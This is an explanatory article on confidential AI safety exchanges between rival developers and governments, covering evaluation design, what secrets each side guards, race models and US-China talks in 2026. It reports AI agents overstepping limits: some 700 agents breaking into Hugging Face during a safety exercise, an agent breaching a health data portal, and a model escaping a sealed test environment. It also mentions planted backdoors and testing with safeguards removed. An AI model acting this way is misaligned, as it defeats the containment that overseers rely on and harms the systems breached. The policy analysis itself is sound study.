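# Confidential technical safety collaboration between rival AI developers and governments

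## What a confidential safety exchange is and who takes part

In a confidential safety exchange, specialists from two parties that compete with or distrust each other share tests, findings, methods or warnings about dangerous AI systems under agreed limits. The parties can be two companies, a company and a government, or two governments. Each would have to disclose some information and would try to withhold other information.

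A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, that could cause serious harm. To take an example with invented figures, suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a company's computer network without human help. They build an imitation network of about thirty machines, with the old software and reused passwords of a real office, and place a marked file on the best-protected server. They give the model a command line on one machine at the edge of the network, tell it to fetch the file, and let it work for some hours. They run the test ten times, resetting everything after each run. At the end they have a score, such as three successes in ten, and a log of every command the model issued.

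The model in question usually belongs to a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Physically, the model is a very large file of numbers called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, and one of the easier alterations is to remove the safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone with enough hardware, including a foreign government, can then download such an open-weight model and put it through the network test without asking permission. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an interface that takes in text and returns text. Outsiders can test these closed models only as far as the interface allows, and before release they can test them only if the developer gives them access. The need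 for an arrangement therefore arises mostly with closed models.

### The same test in three settings

If one company has written a good network test and a competitor has the new model, they can bring the two together in a couple of ways. The first company can give the competitor the imitation network to run in-house. This keeps the model private but reveals the test, and the first company has to take the reported score on trust. Alternatively, the competitor can open an account for the first company's testers, with some safeguards switched off, and the testers run the network on their own machines while the model responds over the interface. The competitor keeps the weights, but its servers receive everything the testers send, so its engineers could reconstruct much of the test from their logs unless the contract limits what they keep. The testers also receive a great deal of the model's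 output, so the contract has to address the possibility that they use it for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities.

OpenAI and Anthropic worked roughly in this second way in 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's released models. Companies also have a standing body for working together, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. It gives developers a place to compare safety practices, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

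A government can contribute classified knowledge of how attackers and weapons programs work, which a competitor normally lacks. In the United States this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks by agreement with their developers. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and since the autumn of 2026 it has officially been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The new name matches a September 29 executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. By May 2026, five large American developers were taking part: Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic,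 according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

For the network test, the developer would give CAISI's testers the model before release, often with reduced safeguards or none, as CAISI says developers frequently do. Testers use such versions because a refusal reveals very little about ability. A model that refuses to attack the imitation network might still be able to do it once somebody finds a way around the refusal, and the government wants to know about that case. Specialists from other agencies can join through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which would matter if the imitation network resembled a real one. The developer learns how its model did and may improve the product as a result, but it may never see the test itself.

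Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that also tests models before release by arrangement with developers. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to ABC News, but it still depends on American companies to send it the leading American models. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release, then reversed itself, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Any exchange between governments therefore depends on what companies are willing and free to share.

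Two rival governments would probably have to run the network test separately. Their specialists could meet to agree on how large the imitation network is, how long the model may work, what tools it gets, and what counts as success. Each side's testers would then follow this procedure at home, on their own country's models, and share only what the two sides had agreed to share. That might be a rough score, which the other side could not check, or just a note that the procedure has a fault.

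The imitation network would also have to be generic. Testing what AI could do to a country's real hospitals or power grid requires detailed knowledge of those systems, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that many governments would not agree to disclose such details to a rival. However, a score from a generic network is less informative about the targets that governments worry about most.

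In public, the United States and China have discussed sharing testing methods at most, and it is not clear that both have gone that far. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10, 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the summit nine days later, reports that Xi Jinping called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks. It does not mention testing, so Bessent's expectation is weak evidence of an exchange.

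### What the parties want to keep secret

Such an exchange involves at least four kinds of secrets with different owners, though people often speak of them as one thing. An arrangement that protects one kind can leave another unprotected.

The weights and the methods behind them belong to the developer. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole model, and nobody can take it back. Methods are harder to protect because they come up in conversation. In the network test, for instance, the model's performance depends heavily on the software that feeds it the results of each command and lets it try again after an error. A tester who sees a clever version of that software learns something useful for building products. Some safety methods also make models perform better. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on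 people's judgments of its answers. When safety work transfers knowledge that makes a rival's systems stronger, the problem is usually called capability leakage.

The content of the test also needs protection, and it belongs to whoever wrote it. If the layout of the imitation network gets into a model's training data, a later model may retrieve the file from memory, and its score would no longer measure skill at breaking in. A developer that knew the test could also train for it. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions can themselves be sensitive, because a serious test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains some of what a weapon-builder would want to know. This secrecy protects the tester from the developer, the reverse of the concern about weights. CAISI has been working since March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping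 data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

Governments sometimes keep the rules of testing secret as well as the questions. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalized a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later found that the administration had not released the text. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the framework. There is a plausible case for hiding the machines and passwords used in a network test, but it is harder to justify hiding who may test what.

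Detailed results are a third category, and their ownership is less clear because producing them takes one party's model and the other's test. Sharing only the score gives away little, but the score does not explain much either. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 11% to 60%, and the score does not show whether the seven failures ended at the first password or one command short of the file. A partner needs the logs to find that out. But the logs of the three successes are worked examples of an attack, and all ten logs show where the model is weak and how it compares with a competitor's.

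Partners can narrow the gap by asking for less. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which uncovers something new about a system, from verification, which confirms or refutes an existing claim. A partner that wanted only to verify the claim "three out of ten" could in principle do so without reading every command, although working out how is itself a technical problem. CAISI used to publish reports on how particular systems performed but stopped. Congress began asking why in August 2026, ABC News reported. The public can therefore know that American testers examined a model without knowing what they found.

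Last, a party may want to hide that the exchange exists. A company might not want competitors to know that it has a new model ready for testing. CAISI handles this by announcing how many evaluations it has completed without listing them. It had completed more than 40 by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Warnings carry a similar risk, because attackers who learn that one company has urgently contacted another about a flaw will know there is a flaw to look for. Between governments the motive is more likely to be political, since officials who help a rival test its systems can expect a backlash at home. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the way states manage the risks of cooperating with a rival is opaque. If so, the public record may understate how much exchange goes on, by an amount that outsiders cannot determine.

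### Parallel work and joint work

These arrangements also differ in how closely the parties have to work together. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" when parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, "collaboration" when they pursue shared goals jointly, and "cooperation" as the term for both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI toward good uses but undertook no joint effort to act on it. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British institutes.

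Under these definitions, two governments that each run the network test at home using a shared procedure are coordinating, and a company that lets a competitor's staff test its model is collaborating. The distinction matters here because it corresponds fairly well to how much the parties expose to each other. Governments coordinating on the network test need to share only the procedure, while collaboration gives one party's people access to the other's model, test or logs, and most of the secrecy problems above arise from that access.

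Some cases are neither parallel nor joint work, as when one government warns another of an accident or gives it technology. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues count this as cooperation, though the Soviet side had no joint task to perform, and they acknowledge that scholars have not settled on definitions. For a confidential exchange, one-way cases deserve as much attention as joint ones because they require the least from the two parties.

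Governments on good terms have a standing forum for both kinds of work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*). It started in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the members at the renaming as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In a pilot joint test, they used software from two members, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. China is not a member, so the most developed forum for comparing tests between governments does not include both the US and China, the two governments with the most reason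 to distrust each other.

### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own with software tools) carried out the kind of network attack described in the example on real networks. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise. It also reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A fault in one company's testing could now do damage on another company's servers or in another country, and the people best placed to give warning worked for a competitor or under a foreign government. In late September, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up an incident channel, an agreed line for warning each other of serious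 events involving AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

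## Deciding whether to exchange with a rival

Governments and companies do not normally help their rivals. Safety is a possible exception, because an accident in one party's AI systems can harm the other. A party that knows how to make such an accident less likely might therefore gain by sharing that knowledge. But sharing would probably reduce its lead, and the knowledge might leak to others.

### Weighing accidents against the lead

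Sharing is worthwhile if the fall in expected accident loss exceeds the value of the lead given up plus the expected cost of leaks. In symbols, the condition is

(p − q) × L > V + C

Here p is the yearly chance that the rival has a serious accident without sharing, and q is the chance with sharing. L is the loss the accident would cause the sharing party, V is the value of the lead that party gives up, and C is the expected loss from leaks.

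The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the rival has a 2% chance of an accident each year and an accident would cause a loss of 1,000 units, for an expected loss of 20 units a year. Full sharing, which here covers test methods, results and safety techniques, cuts the chance by a quarter and costs 6 units. Incident notices, which only tell the rival that something has gone wrong and what to look for, cut the chance by a tenth and cost 0.5 units.

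| Choice | Yearly chance of accident | Expected loss | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 2% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident notices alone | 1.8% | 18 | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Full sharing | 1.5% | 15 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Full sharing, and the rival runs 30% more systems | 1.95% | 19.5 | 0.5 | 6 | −5.5 |

On these figures, incident notices are worth sending and full sharing is not, but the result depends heavily on the guesses. If the accident caused a loss of 1,200 units, full sharing would break even, though notices would still be better, with a net gain of 1.9. Full sharing overtakes notices only when the loss exceeds about 1,830 units. Anyone who argues for a broad exchange therefore has to show that it is better than a narrow one, which is harder than showing that it is better than sharing nothing.

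Real decision-makers have no such figures, but they do have some evidence that p is above zero on both sides. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are one example. Another is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which bypassed a sealed test environment at UK AISI in August 2026, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. Estimates of how bad a future accident could be vary far more, and the parties may disagree about them. Qi (2025), in *超越二元论*, a Chinese article on competition and cooperation in AI, classifies relations between countries by how high a risk is and how easily people can identify it. Qi argues that parties who perceive the level of risk differently also differ in their willingness to cooperate and in the safety measures they take.

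A rival that did not believe in the danger would probably ignore the help, so q would stay close to p. But Chinese authorities seem to take loss of control seriously. According to NDTV, a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The regulator's 2025 version added a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* also cautions that some may read this as the journal's own view, and that the article does not call for slowing down.

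A rival that takes the danger seriously may work out the same safety methods unaided, so sharing them is most valuable when the rival would use them but would not soon find them alone. Similarly, sharing a secret does no harm if the rival already knows it. Bucknall and colleagues found that Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Some of what an official exchange between the two countries would cover has presumably been shared already.

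The condition also leaves out what the sharing party learns. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials have argued that safety talks give the US insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This could benefit the US, though China would presumably learn about American advances too.

### Objections from the nuclear debate

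The United States faced a similar decision when it considered whether to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links. Critics of nuclear safety assistance have argued that it encourages newcomers to build weapons, lets the recipient adopt a riskier military posture, and is politically damaging at home. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, a Chinese article on the "trap" of nuclear analogies, Su and Jia (2025) warn against applying nuclear reasoning to AI without checking whether it fits. They argue that the analogy overlooks substantial differences in how the two technologies work and affect security, and that thinking in Cold War terms may lead people to ignore every country except the US and China.

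The objection about newcomers assumes that a country is more likely to build a bomb if it expects help keeping it safe. This objection is weak for the US and China, because both already have large AI industries and neither would close them for lack of safety advice. It is stronger for less advanced developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and people who dismissed safety concerns ran several of the programs. If fear of an accident is holding a weaker developer back, freely available safety techniques might remove that obstacle. This is a reason to limit who takes part, but not a reason for two parties at the frontier to avoid an exchange.

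Of the objections to sharing nuclear safety technology, the one about riskier postures applies best to AI. A coded lock makes it safer to keep a nuclear weapon ready for use, so a military that receives the lock may keep more weapons ready. Taking more risk because a safety measure has made each act safer is called risk compensation. Similarly, an AI developer with a better way to contain its agents might run more of them or give them access to more tools.

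In the last row of the table, full sharing makes each of the rival's systems a quarter less dangerous, but the rival then runs 30% more systems, so the chance of an accident is 1.5% × 1.3, or 1.95%. The extra systems cancel nearly all of the safety gain. The loss from sharing could also exceed 6 units, because a rival with more systems in use is a stronger competitor. The margin is even smaller for incident notices, whose net benefit in this example would disappear if the rival ran just over 8% more systems.

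The two kinds of help need not produce the same response, however. A containment technique makes it less risky to run more systems, whereas news of an accident would more likely make a developer cautious. The 30% figure is invented, and any real response would depend on what limits the number of systems a developer runs. A developer short of computing hardware cannot run 30% more systems however safe they are, but risk compensation could be large for one limited mainly by its own safety rules.

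The political objection applies fully to AI. President Donald Trump does not want the US to share its technological lead with China, according to VOA. On the day he met Xi in November 2026, he said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. Political backlash mainly hurts the officials who make the decision, so they may reject an exchange that would benefit their country. Incident notices are easier to defend at home than shared safety research because officials can present them as protection against foreign accidents.

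### Models of technology races

Formal models of races give a reason to worry about information on how capable each side is, whereas the comparison so far has treated information as reducing accidents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that started much of this work.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety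 level that gives it the highest expected payoff, given the others' choices.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
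| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. With partial knowledge, each team knows only its own capability and the weak teams take the risks, so the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak. With full knowledge, the leader cuts precautions whenever the runner-up is close. As μ grows, the probability of a close runner-up falls more slowly than the probability that all the teams are weak, so full knowledge is more dangerous than partial knowledge when μ is large. With low enmity and a small μ, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge, as the last row shows, so the abstract's conclusion that danger increases the more teams know about each other does not hold in every case.

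The model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this by adding luck. In their version two states compete, and a number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a performance lead matters. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performance levels after subtracting safety, the first state wins with probability

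e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For example, a state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

The result depends on how much luck affects who wins. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more and a state gains little by cutting precautions. Public knowledge of capabilities then makes the race safer than private knowledge does, because a state that sees it is far behind has no reason to gamble. When decisiveness is high, public knowledge can be more dangerous, because two states that see they are close have a strong reason to cut precautions. In the main numerical example, with high enmity, this switch happens at a decisiveness of m = 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that danger grows with enmity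 and is greater when the loser's systems can cause a disaster too, which is clearly the case with AI because every developer runs its own models.

They illustrate the theory with history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing them, and the US, believing it was far behind, built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviets had 4. Credible information might have prevented that buildup. After the Sputnik launch, by contrast, public proof of a small Soviet lead set off the space race. These four cases, including two nuclear examples, are hand-picked, so they show that the mechanism is plausible but not how often it operates.

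It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026), many researchers believe that the first company whose models can keep improving their own successors might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. If governments share that belief, they will act as if m were high, and the model then favors keeping capabilities private. That is a strong reason to withhold test scores, which reveal how capable an AI model is. It is a much weaker reason to withhold incident notices, because a notice that agents escaped through a certain kind of flaw reveals far less about the developer's capability than a list of scores does.

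Neither model explicitly includes a safety exchange, but the model of Armstrong and colleagues can be used to calculate what would happen if shared research let every team add safety with less loss of performance. Halving the performance lost per unit of safety has the same effect on the ranking of teams as doubling μ. With enmity at 1, the chance of disaster then falls from 67% to 42%, even if everyone's capability also becomes public. The benefit of losing less performance to safety can therefore outweigh the harm from extra information. The calculation covers only the first powerful AI, so it leaves out risk compensation through a larger number of systems.

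The more recent *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and react, speeding up or pausing at any time while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern. At intermediate levels the firms may either race or pace themselves, and at high levels only pacing is stable. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. Openness about capabilities therefore helps in this model. This is the opposite of the warning in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose once and cannot respond to what they later learn.

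Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the US and China. They did not model sharing either, but two of their findings suggest that the type of safety work matters. A safety threshold that rises faster favors pacing, while a lower risk from exceeding it by a given amount favors racing. Sharing work that helps people handle more capable systems safely would then encourage restraint, but sharing work that only makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold could encourage racing. Even very fast safety progress does not rule out racing in their model.

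Leakage could also change what a weaker rival does with a risky technology. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. Safety work that happened to close the gap might then lead the laggard to use it sooner. A leader could try to make its help conditional. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and finds that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

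All these models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people instead, varying the maximum private risk across three versions of a race game. Being behind pushed players toward unsafe choices. If officials behave similarly, the most dangerous thing a government could learn from an exchange is that it is behind. However, participants in a game have much less at stake than governments do, and no advisers to restrain them.

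### Positions in 2026

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China and Western countries, have issued consensus statements in favor of international cooperation, on the grounds that no single country can manage a risk that crosses borders. Bucknall and colleagues make the same argument more generally. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes a similar case for official talks in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), calling continued dialogue a strategic necessity that cannot end competition but can keep it from causing a crisis. In the US, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further, proposing that the two countries share AI research.

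Senior US officials have replied that nobody could credibly enforce or verify an agreement with China, and Trump's team was divided in September over whether to negotiate, the Los Angeles Times reported. This objection is serious for a joint slowdown, in which a party that keeps its promise loses if the other cheats, but weaker for incident notices. A country that receives a warning about a flaw can check its own systems for it and loses little if the warning is false, though the rival could still stay silent about its own accidents.

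Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development while keeping the US ahead. In September 2026 he called for "pacing the frontier", which Fudenberg and Koh summarize as slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. He has also long supported US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. The two positions are consistent if a developer well ahead of its rivals can pause for safety without losing its place. On this view V is large, because a developer that gives up part of its lead also gives up time for precautions.

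Chinese state media rejected the proposal. *China Daily* said that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", and *Global Times* argued that excluding China would raise the costs of trial and error and the risk of losing control, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Both newspapers have an obvious interest in the matter, but a rival that has to discover each failure for itself will probably have more accidents. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects instead to racing to stay ahead. Supporters of racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, and that supporters may overestimate what the winner gains. Neither objection shows that a leader should share its technology, but both are reasons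 to put less value on a lead gained by racing.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the US and China can agree on much more than an incident channel. In VOA's paraphrase, he said the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. He thinks the US is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives some support to this worry, because it predicts the most corner-cutting in a decisive race when the gap is narrow and visible. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help the two governments understand the risks and build confidence. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution is somewhat more hopeful. She did not expect a breakthrough in November, but said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

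The November summit partly tested McGuire's view and mostly supports it. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs, though China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the September results, but it is a statement of principle that requires neither side to show the other anything. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports.

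Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute in Beijing, favors agreeing on terms for AI risks without sharing technology. Experts have already done some of this work. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019, and that each side has published three reports on AI terms. Agreeing on terms carries almost no risk, because it reveals no methods. Shared terms don't prevent accidents by themselves, so their value depends on how the two sides later use them.

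Shared definitions of key terms may be essential for incident notices. As jacquesthibs notes, the phrase in the journal *Qiushi* that English speakers would translate as "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and some Chinese readers take it that way. Such ambiguity matters more in an urgent message between governments than in a journal article, because the recipient might have to decide within hours whether the sender was describing a system that had escaped its operators or a model that had improved faster than expected.

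## Choosing what to exchange

Agreeing on terms is relatively easy. Most other things specialists might exchange are harder to judge, because they could strengthen the rival or reveal something about the sender.

### Four risks and four areas

Bucknall and colleagues provide a framework for this choice. They name four risks that a country runs when it cooperates with a rival on technical AI safety:

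- **Advancing the global frontier.** Safety work can make everyone's models more capable or easier to put into use. A country that wanted those gains for itself would object even if its rival gained no more than it did.
- **Advancing the rival in particular.** A leader may give away more than it receives, either through the results of the work or because the rival gets access to its knowledge and resources.
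- **Exposing other sensitive information.** "Other" here refers to strategic technology outside AI, such as the defenses of a country's digital infrastructure.
- **Giving an opening for harm.** A partner could plant a backdoor (a hidden way in) in a system that the two sides build together, or misuse resources that the other side shares.

They apply these risks to four areas in which cooperation has begun or has prominent advocates. Verification mechanisms check claims, for example about how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including developers' safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations are the tests and the methods for running them. The ratings are as follows:

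| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

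Protocols are the best choice because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Neither side needs access to the other's models, and the parties can leave out topics that bear on national security. The remaining danger is that a country will use the process to favor its own industry. Bucknall and colleagues regard such misuse as the exception, but they give the example of Chinese actors who pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and then used world trade rules to justify enforcing them on foreign companies in China.

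Verification is nearly as suitable for collaboration. Confirming how much computing power a training run used does not improve the model, and the parties can agree to check only properties that both already know about. Similarly, members of the Open Skies Treaty let each other's aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. But an inspector who visits a data center to check its hardware may also learn about its security systems, and designing a check that runs on a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip. A partner might also plant a flaw in the check that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification mechanisms in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

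Infrastructure is the worst candidate for exchange because it has so many uses. Software for safety research could speed up other AI research, though the effect may be small given how much software already exists. A partner could plant a backdoor in a shared computing cluster or use it to build something harmful. If the cluster builds on existing national systems, the host may also have to reveal how those work. But rivals that share a cluster are more likely to notice what the other is doing with it.

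Evaluations measure a model without improving it, but good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival can use that skill for other purposes. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now include this in their models' standing instructions. A test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress toward it. The "moderate" exposure rating comes from tests that draw on specialist knowledge, in fields such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. Writing test questions together gives a partner little chance to do harm, but joint testing gives it more, because the partner's staff may get access to the model.

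This result is awkward for governments because they have been keenest to share evaluations. Allies have run joint tests, and Bessent expected the US and China to exchange testing practices. Verification is safer to work on but less useful for now. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that countries cannot prove to each other that their AI systems have certain properties until researchers solve several open technical problems. Rivals could therefore research verification together, but they could not yet rely on the results. Bucknall and colleagues say that cooperation in the two riskier areas is more challenging, but they do not tell governments to avoid it.

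### How much weight the ratings can bear

The ratings are the judgment of 22 authors, who did not measure leaks or score past exchanges. They describe their lists of risks and areas as incomplete and leave the specific benefits of each area to later work. No rating is higher than "moderate", and without an example of a "high" rating, readers will find it hard to know how bad "moderate" is.

Each row also covers very different things. Inspect and Moonshot, the British and Singaporean testing software, count as infrastructure, yet Bucknall and colleagues think sharing high-level software of this kind probably exposes nothing sensitive. A test of whether a model gives biased answers is in the same row as a test of whether it will help with nerve agents. An official considering an exchange would learn more by assessing the four risks for that item than by looking up its area.

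A more serious gap is that the four risks cover knowledge that would improve a rival's AI and secrets from outside AI, but not information about how capable a country's own models are. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) treats disclosing this information and spreading know-how as the two main dangers of Track II dialogues, which are talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments.

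Guest and Williams describe several ways a rival could use such information. If it learns that a country has excellent AI cyber defenses, it can invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete in some other way. If it learns that the AI in a country's infrastructure is fragile, it knows what to attack. A rival that is more certain about a country's military AI may also act more boldly. If Bucknall and colleagues had counted this as a fifth risk, evaluations would probably have done worse, since many are meant to find out how capable a model is, but protocols would hardly have changed.

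Later work is more favorable to sharing evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) drew on a May 2026 meeting with participants from 13 countries. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. It lists several "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that competitors can share with minimal downside. These include risk evaluations, some verification mechanisms, risk-management standards, and the thresholds at which a risk requires action. The paper compares such work to Boeing and Airbus collaborating on aviation safety while competing for customers.

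However, this support is not independent, because Bengio and colleagues cite the earlier framework for the idea, and several people, including Bucknall and Bengio, contributed to both documents. Bengio and colleagues mainly argue that AI incidents harm everyone. That explains why rivals might want to share evaluations, but it does not show that sharing them is safe.

Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* chose topics differently, by looking for common ground in more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries and setting aside topics that were too sensitive. This method shows which topics both sides are willing to discuss, but not what either would lose by discussing them in detail.

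Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports a poll, taken before the September 2026 summit, in which 13 experts rated twelve possible topics for US-China talks on feasibility and value. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in Track II dialogues. The former officials saw a better than 50% chance of productive talks on only two topics: nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics included the risk of AI helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The poll is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept, because it covered only 13 people, whom Kimmel found through professional contacts and referrals.

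After Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to hold talks on AI, some Chinese experts similarly expected discussions of crime and terrorism to be more fruitful than discussions of defense. They included Wang, in *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, and other researchers at Tsinghua. Terrorists with weapons threaten both governments, so it makes sense that experts in both countries would see room for cooperation there.

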